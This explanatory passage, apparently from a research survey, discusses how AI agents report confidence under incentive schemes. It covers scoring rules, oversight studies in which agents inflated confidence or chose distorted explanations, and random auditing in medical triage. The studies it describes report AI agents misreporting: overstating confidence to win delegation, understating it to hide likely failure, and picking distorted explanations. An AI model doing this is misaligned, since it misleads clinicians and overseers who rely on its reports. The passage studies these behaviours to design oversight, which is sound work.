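Logarithmic loss avoids the limit because its penalty for a confident error is unbounded, so a reserve always exists. At the same ratio of 0.09, the reserve is about 0.98. But Damani and colleagues point out that a logarithmic reward can lead a model that chooses its own answers to answer incorrectly on purpose. Tan and colleagues found no sign of this when they reduced the weight of the logarithmic term to about 0.19.

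The reserve protects the decision to act or refer, but not other people who read the reported number. An agent with a 90 percent chance of being right would report 98 percent, so a clinician would see a 2 percent risk of error instead of 10 percent. Lovén and Tarkoma give the hypothetical example of a triage score, where someone must correct the reports themselves instead of offsetting the exaggeration with a higher threshold. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published trial of a reserve rule in medicine.

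Experiments on the oversight of language-model agents cast doubt on the assumption that agents exaggerate their confidence rationally. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a user sees an agent's confidence in each task and decides whether to delegate the task or do it herself. The model agent severely inflated its confidence in nearly every situation, but it did not follow the theoretical optimum closely, and it inflated less than predicted where full inflation would have been optimal.

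*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested agents in a system that selected among them based partly on their reported confidence. The agents systematically overstated their confidence, but much less when they had help calculating their payoffs. Some of the overstatement may therefore have happened because they failed to work out what was in their interest. A reserve depends on weak agents recognizing that they would lose more from a false claim than they would gain from approval.

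*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a similar gap between following a stated incentive and working one out from a rule. Models chose among truthful and distorted reports about the factors behind their answers. They almost always chose the report with the highest expected payoff when they were shown the payoffs, but they chose truthful reports much less often when they were shown only a description of the audit policy, even if that policy made truthfulness optimal. An overseer therefore cannot assume that publishing a rule will make a model respond to it as theory predicts.

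Referral also leaves some outcomes unobserved. In *The Confidence Game*, the user learns whether the agent would have succeeded only if she delegates the task. An agent that expects to fail can protect its reputation by reporting low confidence so that she doesn't delegate. Auditing randomly chosen cases at a rate that doesn't depend on the report would remove this advantage. In the audit study's simulations of optimal reporting, truthful reports were best in every case when the audit rate didn't depend on the report. They were best in 98.4 percent of cases when the rate could vary with the report but never fell below 10 percent.

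For the medical agent, this would mean sending a random share of cases to a radiologist, regardless of the confidence the agent reported, and scoring the agent on the result it would have issued without review. A separate model whose reward doesn't depend on approval could also estimate the chance of success. That would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but not necessarily overconfidence. The separate reviewers in the study by Kaddour and colleagues were overconfident even though they gained nothing from approval.
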